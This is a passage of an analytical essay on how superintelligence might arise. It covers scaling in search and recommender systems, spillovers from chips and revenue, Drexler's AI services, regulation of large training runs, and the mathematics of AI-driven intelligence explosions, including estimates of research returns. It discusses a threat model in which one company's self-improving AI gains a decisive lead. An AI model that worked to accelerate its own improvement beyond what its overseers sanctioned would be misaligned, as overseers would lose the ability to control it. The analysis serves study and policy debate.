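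Kevin Kelly, who later doubted superintelligence over the idea of a single scale of intelligence, once described something close to the direct route. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) took Google's success as a sign of how AI would arrive. As more people used the web, they would teach it more and make it more useful, which would attract still more users and money. He thought a billion people clicking on links would do more than dozens of geniuses in a university laboratory, and that the first genuine AI would probably emerge from the web rather than from a standalone supercomputer. In *Wired* in 2014, he argued that Google was using search to improve its AI rather than the reverse, and predicted that AI would be its main product by 2024.

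Kelly's forecast was early, at least judged by revenue. Fortune puts Google's income from search advertising in 2024 at just under $200 billion. In the talk *Technium Unbound*, Kelly (2014) said that AI would not come from a "standalone company". He was partly right about where machines would get their knowledge, since language models learn from text that an enormous number of people wrote. But a small number of companies train those models in their own data centres.

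Kelly's loop also has diminishing returns. When an engine estimates how often people like a given result, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many clicks make the estimate only ten times as precise. More users help a great deal with rare queries, for which data are scarce, but very little with common ones.

### How far small steps go

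Suppose a ranking score improves by 1 percent every quarter. After ten years, it would be about 49 percent higher (1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.49). If the score is the share of searches that leave the user satisfied, it might rise from 50 percent to about 74 percent. The ranker would be much better and probably very profitable, but it would still take a query and return a list. At the same rate, the score would reach its maximum of 100 percent after about seventeen and a half years.

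Even a perfect score would mean only that the engine handled the queries people gave it, and people choose queries according to what they think it can do. In 2015 hardly anyone typed in the facts of a dispute and expected Google to write the contract that would settle it, so being unable to do this didn't lower the engine's score. New abilities tended to come from new products. Page told Fortune (2014) that Google's new ventures had grown out of search. People often searched for places and directions, for instance, so the company added maps. The company's offerings gradually broadened, but engineers had to build each addition, because tuning the old ranker would not have produced a map.

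Recommender systems provide a better test of the direct route because engineers have built some of them on the same scale as language models in the past few years. Older systems rely on thousands of hand-designed features, such as how often a user clicks on posts about a certain topic. Zhai and colleagues report that most of these systems gain little from extra computing power. They replaced the features with one long chronological sequence of items and actions, and trained a model on it much as engineers train language models on sequences of words. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes both retrieval and ranking in this design as next-token prediction, the task language models perform.

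Meta's new recommendation model has 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It improved results in live tests by 12.4 percent, and its quality followed a power law as training compute grew a thousandfold. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that the older type of recommendation model stops improving at about 200 billion parameters. *Scaling Law of Large Sequential Recommendation Models* (2023) found steady gains from size in models with up to 0.8 billion parameters.

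Later work supports the approach but finds limits. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) compared Meta's architecture with a standard transformer, the design that language models use, and found no clear advantage, even though the Meta version had about one and a half times as many parameters. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a Netflix model with a billion parameters that beat one with 2 million on every task reported. The paper also found that different tasks improve at different rates and seem to have different ceilings. At LinkedIn, Xu and colleagues raised the click-through rate by 6.02 percent and conversions by 4.45 percent. However, adding layers to the part of their model that reads the user's history stopped helping beyond a moderate depth unless other parts grew too.

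Such ceilings are not surprising. Researchers often describe the effect of compute with an equation of the form

L = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C is the compute used in training, a and α are positive constants, and L∞ is the error that remains however much compute one adds. What someone watches on a Tuesday evening depends partly on their mood and on who else is in the room. If the system has no information about these things, L∞ is large, and the commercial pressure to understand the user better runs out well before the system understands everything about them. Predicting text also has a floor. But a model that predicts the next line of a proof or a legal judgment can keep gaining from a grasp of mathematics or law, which would hardly improve its guess about the next video.

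GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, less than an eighth as many as Meta's recommender. Zhai and colleagues note that large recommender systems have to process far more tokens in a day than GPT-3 did in its whole training. Yet GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple programs, while the recommender predicts items and actions. A large model with a huge supply of data did not develop general ability when the data consisted of likes and skips.

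To become general, language models needed training data that covered most subjects people write about, then further training to follow instructions and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They also needed tools, such as the ability to run code, before they could work for hours on one task. OpenAI, which did most to popularise general-purpose language models, had no search engine or video site when it built GPT-3, so it did not develop them by improving a search or recommendation system.

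Companies have also begun to use general AI in their recommendation products. Yi, Baugher and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, took a language model already trained on general text, trained it further on data from their own field, and taught it to recommend videos. It did substantially better at retrieval than a heavily optimised production model. The method uses semantic IDs, short codes that a model can generate piece by piece, as it generates words. Similar items can share parts of their codes, which gives the system some basis for recommending a new video that nobody has watched. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) lists Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou among the companies that also use such codes in ranking. According to *Catalog-Native LLM* (2025), generative recommenders need heavy compute and careful fine-tuning, which helps explain why companies didn't replace their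 old systems at once.

### Chips, methods and money

The spillover route has much better historical support, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, is the clearest case. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but saw no need for them, because its data centres had spare capacity that was practically free. In 2013 Google forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would require it to double its data centres. The company started an urgent project and had a new chip in service 15 months later. On average, the chip ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of the time.

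The same chip then served very different purposes. The workloads in the paper include part of Google's translation system, RankBrain, which helped to rank search results, and AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo's type of network accounted for only 5 percent of the demand, so a Go program would hardly have justified the project by itself. The first TPU could run models but not train them, and Google bought ordinary graphics chips for training. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) describes how the company moved from chips for running models to systems that could also train them. Google has used later TPUs to train its Gemini language models.

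Commercial demand sped up the development of such hardware, but that demand didn't have to come from search. Most other laboratories trained their models on graphics chips, which were originally made for video games. Without voice search, Google would probably have built the TPU later or bought more graphics chips.

The transformer also fits the argument imperfectly, because it was developed mainly for translation and became a general method for language before search adopted it. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the design. Earlier translation systems usually read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares every word with every other word and works out how much each should influence the rest. It can do this for the whole sentence at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. In 2018 another Google team used the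 design for BERT, a model that learns by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. Google added BERT to its search engine in 2019, after which the engine could handle the query about the Brazilian traveller. Google said the change would improve about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. This history supports the broad claim that commercial language products contribute to general AI better than it supports the narrower claim that work on search ranking does.

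Products also supplied data and staff. Kelly's talk describes an experiment in which Google's system processed stills from about a million YouTube clips and produced a picture of a cat, although nobody had given it any information about cats. Not every investment succeeded. Kurzweil's group at Google was using hierarchical hidden Markov models in 2014, but transformers later became the standard approach. A company with a very profitable product can afford several such attempts and needs only one to work.

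Money is probably the largest spillover. According to Fortune, Google's search advertising revenue was $80 million in 2000. By 2024 it had grown about 2,500-fold, to roughly $200 billion a year. If revenue rose in proportion to ranking quality, a 1 percent improvement would then be worth about $2 billion a year, enough to pay 2,000 engineers a million dollars each. This is why companies pursue improvements that users barely notice.

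Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. SiliconANGLE reported in July that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, roughly equal to Google's search advertising revenue in 2024. These totals include computers that the companies rent to customers, machines that rank posts and, at Amazon, warehouses, so they do not measure spending on general AI. Still, a laboratory inside one of these companies can use far more equipment than any university could afford.

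Page expected computing power to matter most. *Google Speaks* quotes him as saying that AI would take "a lot of computation" rather than clever algorithms, on the grounds that human DNA compresses to only about 600 megabytes. This argument is weak because the brain that a genome builds still needs years of experience to learn much. His conclusion has held up better, although the transformer was a clever algorithm and made the extra computation far more useful.

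### AI answers and Drexler's services

Google's search page now looks more like what Page described. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie notes in *The Future of Search* (2025) that an "AI Overview" often appears above the links. To users, the search engine seems to have gradually become more intelligent, but Google added a language model to an engine that still finds and ranks pages. The direct route therefore fits users' experience of the product but is a poor explanation of where its intelligence came from.

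In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes how AI could become general without any single product becoming general. He imagines a collection of systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services, that each do a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking a proof. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could extend to any task people wanted done, and do it better than people, without any one machine having its own goals or plans for the distant future. Drexler thinks AI could still accelerate its own development this way, because automated research would improve the tools of research.

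This is a more plausible version of the direct route, since search, speech recognition and translation are all services in Drexler's sense. A collection of such services could have the same consequences as a single superintelligent system. One objection is that most valuable work involves combining tasks. If someone has to decide which services to call, in what order, and what to do when one fails, customers will pay for a system that does this too. That system would look much like the general agent Drexler wanted to do without. He can reply that even a planner can have a limited assignment, a budget and a deadline. But even if services are technically possible, companies may have an incentive to abandon such limits when a less restricted system earns more.

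Developments since 2019 partly support Drexler's view. Companies do sell AI as many separate services, but these often run on a few general models. Yi and colleagues' video recommender began as a language model, and the Netflix model is meant to support several tasks from one shared core. Drexler's view suggests that generality would come from accumulating specialised systems, but in these cases engineers started with a broad model and specialised it.

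### Is there a step that anyone would forbid?

The view that superintelligence will arrive gradually can be used to argue against banning it. Nobody would ban a correction for misspelled queries, a better guess at which film someone wants or a chip that makes voice search cheaper. If superintelligence is only the sum of such steps, there seems to be no point at which a government could reasonably stop it. Kelly (2014) takes a similar view of technology in general in *The Technium*, arguing that prohibitions only postpone a technology and that people can steer it only by using it. He also observes that progress of 1 percent a year becomes very powerful when it compounds.

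But a series of harmless steps can include a few that are much larger than the rest and easy to identify. Training a leading language model is one of them. Zhai and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took one to two months on thousands of graphics chips, and leading models now use far more compute. Executives have to approve the budget, and suppliers have to deliver the chips and electricity. A quarterly adjustment to a ranking system needs nothing comparable. A government could therefore restrict the largest training runs without restricting small improvements such as better spelling correction, though it might not be able to enforce the restriction.

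Large recommenders make the boundary somewhat less clear. Zhai and colleagues tested theirs with up to roughly as much training compute as GPT-3 used, so a limit set at that level would affect an ordinary commercial product. The European Union's AI Act currently sets a higher threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times the number used to train GPT-3. An inspector could also check what the model predicts, since a system that outputs only items and actions is easy to distinguish from one that writes software.

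The same general model may now answer search queries and do research. When Google trains a larger one, it can truthfully call the work an improvement to search, even if the most important new ability is designing experiments. A rule that exempted product development would then exempt nearly everything, so a rule would have to depend instead on the size of the training run or on what the finished model can do.

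## How AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress

When AI systems do AI research, finding a better way to train models also produces better researchers for the next round, whereas a human researcher who makes the same discovery improves only the models. The fourth claim in the argument, that AI systems will speed up their own improvement enough to cause an intelligence explosion, depends on this difference.

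### Once around the loop

Suppose a company uses a thousand copies of a model as researchers. They propose changes to the training method, write the code and test each change on small models. One change halves the computation needed to run a model of the same ability. The company trains a new model with this change and can now run two thousand copies on the same chips. If the change had made the model more capable instead, the company would have had a thousand better researchers. Either way, it starts the next round with more research labour without having bought more chips.

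AI can speed up its own progress while people are still involved. At first, people may choose the questions and throw out the bad ideas, so a better model saves only part of their time. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work. Chan and colleagues think this growing share may distinguish the loop from earlier cases of technology improving itself.

How long each round of improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. A software improvement usually takes effect only after a company trains a new model, which takes about three months, although adjusting an existing model is quicker. A better chip design helps only after factories have adopted it and produced a stock of the new chips. Making more chips than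 existing factories can produce requires building new factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

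Forethought estimated these odds and limits itself and calls them very rough. It assumes that AI has taken over all the work in question, and it leaves out obstacles such as regulation and war. The loop with the shortest delay is the least likely to accelerate. Chip production has the best odds because robots that can build factories can also build robots. Doubling the number of robots therefore doubles the rate at which they can build more, and any improvement in their design adds to the acceleration.

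Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, since it happens entirely on computers and AI companies have records of how their own staff do it. Chip designers rely more on knowledge that experienced engineers pass on in person, and chip production needs capable robots. An explosion could still happen if the software feedback loop is weak. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent when chip production is included. In one of its scenarios, software improves a thousandfold before progress slows, and rapid progress resumes only after AI has transformed the chip industry. A software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips, would give the least warning, and most of the recent mathematical work concerns this case.

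### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate how much research labour today's chips could supply. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in attempts lasting up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing one number by the other gives

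10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or the equivalent of twenty million researchers. Since the number of tokens in a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, they give a range from two million to two hundred million. The leading AI companies employ thousands.

Present models are not expert researchers, so this workforce is not yet available. The estimate assumes that expert-level models, when they arrive, will need about as much computation to run as present ones. If a day of expert work took a hundred times as much computation, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The estimate also uses all the chips that the company has for running models. If the company kept nine tenths of those chips for its customers as well, the figure would fall further, to 20,000. The figure of twenty million is therefore sensitive to these assumptions, but the conclusion that AI researchers would outnumber human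 ones holds even under fairly pessimistic ones.

If 20 million AI researchers replaced 5,000 people, the workforce would grow 4,000-fold, but progress would not become thousands of times faster. Many of the AI researchers would duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, and all of them would need chips for experiments. Research would be about 63 times as fast if its pace rose with the square root of the workforce, and about eight times as fast if it rose with the fourth root.

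### When the loop accelerates

A jump in the size of the workforce speeds up research once. Whether progress then goes on accelerating depends on whether research labour grows quickly enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements. Chan and colleagues study this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which quality rises. The exponent λ describes how strongly the pace of progress responds to more labour at one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5 they make it only 41 percent faster. The exponent β describes how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

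(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. An industry can prevent this by hiring more people, but it eventually runs out of people to hire.

Under full automation, better software supplies the extra labour. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation, and writing c for k^λ, gives

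(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists express the same condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Progress accelerates when r is above 1. If research labour doubles once, r is the number of times software quality can then double before growth slows to its earlier rate. If r is 2, one doubling of labour produces two doublings of quality, which quadruple the labour. If r is 0.5, the same doubling of labour produces only half a doubling of quality, so progress gradually slows.

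Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only about 76 percent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

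If λ − β were −0.2 instead, each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the one before. The first three would take 4.5, 5.2 and 5.9 months, and the ninth nearly 14. All nine would take a little over six years. Software would still improve 512-fold, which could be enough to change the world, but people would see progress slowing down.

An r above 1 makes acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute, but the acceleration may be too slight to cause an explosion. If λ exceeded β by only 0.05, progress would have to continue for about 66 doublings to become ten times as fast, and Forethought's trillionfold limit allows only about 40. Progress would reach that limit after roughly eight years, at four times its starting speed.

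The 17-month result also depends on an unusually high value of λ. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that λ is at most 1 in the economic theory behind the equation, because people who do research at the same time get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration would vanish. Holding β fixed may be unfair to Chan and colleagues, since the same historical data would probably yield a lower β if λ were lower. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays at their value of about 1.39, β is 0.72 and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them.

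Setting E proportional to A is reasonable if better software means cheaper copies, but harder to justify if it means more capable models. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in step with gains in capability. The error could go either way. For example, if a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, a gain in ability is worth more than the equation allows. Ord observes that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion". He suggests treating them as something of a lower bound, since AIs doing research could also work on becoming more intelligent when that was a better use of their time.

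### Why the time around the loop matters

If the series in the example continued, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, when software quality would become infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects literal infinity. He asks the more useful question of what has to happen for growth even to head in that direction.

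He starts from the same equation in a shorter form:

dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Ord calls this exponent r, but it differs from the ratio λ/β, although each is above 1 whenever the other is. (In the example both are about 1.39 because β is so close to 1.) When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is even slightly greater, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that the equation allows nothing between these two cases only because it uses a simple power of A. If the rate of increase is instead A · log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. This could happen if A counted AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew.

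Ord's main correction concerns delay. In the equation, an improvement raises research labour as soon as it is discovered, but in practice a company has to test it and train an AI model. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why it matters. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, the researchers run on the computers they improve, so successive doublings of speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Speed reaches infinity in Solomonoff's model because the rounds get shorter, and bigger improvements in each round would not have the same effect.

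For example, suppose every generation of AI takes three months, but the first multiplies capability by two, the second by four, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. Capability would rise more than 32,000-fold in a year, and the time it takes to double would fall from three months to about eleven days. But capability would still be finite at every date, because there would be only four generations a year and each would add a finite amount.

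Ord states the general condition as a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the *n*th generation and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

1. the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, and
2. the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite.

Neither condition can make up for the other. Suppose the generations last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. Their lengths approach zero, but the total time still grows without limit, so even enormous improvements in each generation cannot produce infinity in a finite time. If the *n*th generation instead takes 12/*n*² months, the total is less than 20 months, and improving by the same small amount each time is enough to produce infinity.

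It's hard to see how generation times could keep shrinking towards zero. Ord notes that feedback loops in AI range from seconds, for rewriting the program that directs a finished model, to decades, for developing a successor to today's chip-making machines. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. He thinks the slower ones probably have a minimum length. In an explosion, growth might therefore accelerate while AI shortened the loop, become exponential, though still very fast, once the loop could not get any shorter, and finally level off.

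In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, much less than the three months it now takes to train a model. If better software could increase research labour only once every three months, progress would become ten times as fast after roughly two years, with the same λ and β. A delay of a few months therefore prevents progress from becoming infinitely fast, but postpones dangerously fast progress only slightly. Ord stresses that slower growth may not be safe either. If AI only made research ten times as fast, society would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

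The theorem also affects what anyone can learn from the start of an explosion. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be faster than exponential, but it would not mean that growth was heading for infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against reading too much into charts of METR's time horizon, which could in theory become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, however badly it did on others.

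### Why earlier loops did not explode

Engineers used tools to make better tools long before computers existed. In a 2010 passage quoted in Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Naam described the chip company Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself, because its new chips speed up the computers that help design the next ones. But Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and Naam concluded that a feedback loop can easily run into other forces that hold it back.

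Intel was also the main example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He guessed that using computers from 1998 or 2018 would hardly change how fast Intel's engineers worked, because they do most of their thinking with their brains, which new chips don't speed up. The next generation of chips might take 19 or 17 months instead of 18. In the equation, E hardly depends on A. On Yudkowsky's guess, each doubling of computer performance would speed up chip research by about 1 percent, far too little to overcome even mild diminishing returns.

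A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on old computers because the design needs too much simulation. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together without spending a large part of its income. The commenter may have been right about the simulations, but faster computers wouldn't necessarily speed up chip design much, just as a surgeon needs lights but wouldn't do twice as many operations if they were twice as bright.

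Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were programs running on Intel's chips, with robots and factories that sped up to match. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model. With chips from six doublings in the future, the engineers would seem to an outside observer to work 64 times as fast. He called the scenario unrealistic and regretted that it dealt only with faster minds, since he thought smarter ones mattered more. He also accepted that a loop with weak enough returns (an r below 1) would run more slowly than the original process.

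Automated AI researchers would be more like these imaginary engineers than like Intel's real ones, because they would run on the software they were improving. This answers the objection that technology has always improved itself without exploding, but it does not show that r is above 1, or that experiments and training runs would speed up along with the researchers.

The economist Robin Hanson offered a different historical comparison in a long exchange with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities.) Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that perfects a set of tools for improving its own tools, keeps them secret and emerges ready to dominate most industries. He thought that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to trying this.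 Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was far ahead of his time, but his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better mouse did not give the team better brains. He argued more generally that whatever does the improving has nearly always stayed the same while its products changed. Writing and science helped people think but barely changed the brain. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no such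 fixed part.

Hanson tested this idea against history. He reasoned that if changes to the improver itself matter most, human culture should have raised growth rates far more than anything people did later, with writing and science causing the next largest increases. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, and farming probably led to writing rather than the reverse. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to predict economic growth, which he considered a poor measure of how quickly knowledge improves. Hanson also argued that a system able to change every part of itself may be unable to identify which changes would help. This objection seems more serious to me because it applies even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else.

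### One project or the whole economy

At a debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky described the scenario he expected as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then overtakes everyone else. Hanson thought this had a small chance of happening and was glad someone was working on it, but he expected a much broader process. Edinburgh had an early lead during the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed to trade with other places and those places could copy what it did. He said farming spread about half by copying and half by farmers taking over land.

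Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what an intelligent machine has to contain. Hanson compared the brain to New York City, which is powerful because there is so much in it, and he thought a machine in a basement would remain far behind unless it could inherit what people know. Yudkowsky replied that the design of the brain must be fairly simple, since only about 30,000 genes specify the whole human body. He thought a limited number of insights might therefore be enough to build an intelligent machine.

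Events since then have favoured Hanson on this point. Language models got most of their knowledge from human writing, and their developers built on published methods such as the transformer. No leading model came from a small team working in isolation. But a single company can own a data centre, so the origins of these models don't settle who would control an intelligence explosion.

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what would let one competitor pull far ahead. The gap grows if early success makes later success easier, and it shrinks if competitors depend on each other's products or can copy each other's ideas. By these standards, the software loop favours a single winner, because a company could run it on chips it already had, keep its discoveries to itself and use each one in the next round. Forethought expects a software-driven explosion to begin in the United States, possibly with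 power concentrated in one company. An explosion that needed better chips would also depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that also needed many more factories would involve mining, construction and energy, and might favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China.

Vinding argues that the system that improves itself is the whole economy. He thinks that even if a million times as many agents began writing better software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. That is a good argument against unlimited growth from software alone. But those limits could take hold after a tenfold improvement or only after a billionfold one, and a company might gain a decisive lead before it needed anything from the rest of the economy.

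Rivals could still limit that lead by copying. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading company's research became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would lack advances that would take 40 months at today's pace. To keep the gap in progress as small as it is now, rivals would have to stay within about 12 days of the leader.

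## Whether better AI gets harder to find as research goes on

AI that does its own research will keep accelerating only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. In most fields, keeping up the same rate of improvement has taken more and more work. Economists have measured this for computer chips, crops and medicines, and a few researchers have tried to measure it for AI.

### Chips, crops and medicines

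The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and his colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

In an earlier working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result, which they call research effort, is the number of graduates the money could have hired. It counts spending on equipment as well as salaries, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. Research productivity is the growth rate of chip density divided by research effort. Density grew by a steady 35 percent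 a year while effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so productivity fell 18-fold. The fall ranges from 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide definition of chip research to 26-fold on the broadest.

Other fields show the same pattern. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields did not grow any faster. Research effort across the American economy has also risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and it has to double every 13 years to maintain the same rate of growth. But research can get easier for a while before it gets harder. The years of life saved per clinical trial on cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

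Falling research productivity doesn't by itself mean that r is below 1. When both research effort and the quality of a technology grow at steady rates, the innovation equation implies

r = λ/β = (growth rate of quality) / (growth rate of research effort)

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, so r is about 5. Bloom and colleagues report this as a β of 0.2, with λ set to 1. For the whole economy their β is 3.4, so r is only about 0.3. Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but they also have some of the highest measured returns to research effort.

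### Estimates for AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting academic papers. For language models, they counted papers that a publication database had tagged with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Chan and colleagues describe the measure slightly differently, as the number of distinct authors who had published in the field. Ho and Whitfill measured software quality by the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If this year's methods need a third as much computation as last year's, quality has tripled.

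Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held and nothing else slowed research, fully automated AI research would accelerate. But the estimates are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues report 90 percent intervals of 0.727 to 2.094 in one subfield, 0.380 to 2.708 in another, and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and the other two include lower values at which progress would slow. If λ is 1, each doubling of quality would take about three times as long as the one before at the bottom of the widest interval, and about a third less time at the top.

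The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. The average λ across the three subfields is 1.40, the figure Ord objected to, which is well above the usual maximum of 1. Bloom and colleagues note that there is no consensus on the right value, and that one economist has considered values above 1 because researchers can help each other as well as get in each other's way. So 1.40 can't be ruled out, but Ho and Whitfill themselves call estimates above 1 unrealistic.

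They think the data are too poor to pin down the two exponents separately, but hope that the ratio, r, is still about right. This is reasonable because a steady trend shows how fast quality grew compared with effort, which is enough to estimate r, even though many pairs of exponents fit that trend equally well. A λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 give an r of about 1.39, as do a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.54. But the choice of pair affects the speed of an explosion. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months with the first pair and after about 30 with the second.

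Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not rely on papers, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Over that period, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. To combine these into one measure of research effort, they assumed that compute's contribution equals its share of the research budget, which they put at about two thirds. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, or 59 percent for compute, and a more careful calculation gave about 75 percent. On these figures, research effort grew roughly 3.2-fold a year while training efficiency grew threefold, which makes r about 0.96, just below the threshold.

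Computer chess provides better data because every version of a chess program has a rating, so researchers can track its quality over time instead of relying on a single average trend. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied the chess engine Stockfish and estimated r at 0.825. They caution that this is weak evidence that the research effort caused the improvement. They also found that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns for chess substantially. If the same is true of OpenAI, 0.96 is too high. For programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, the 90 percent interval for r was 1.279 to 6.897, so software in general doesn't fall on one side of the threshold.

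### Which way the errors push

Because r is a ratio of two growth rates, counting only half the researchers every year does not change it. Leaving researchers out distorts r only if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted. The same applies to the measure of quality.

The clearest reason to think the estimates are too high is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, citing *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025). The transformer brings large efficiency gains when a model is trained with a lot of compute but relatively small gains when compute is scarce. Suppose a new method saves half the computation in a small training run and 95 percent in a very large one.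 If a company adopts it and then builds much larger computers, the efficiency gain from the method will rise from twofold to twentyfold, even if the company's researchers discover nothing more. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so gains of this kind would mostly stop.

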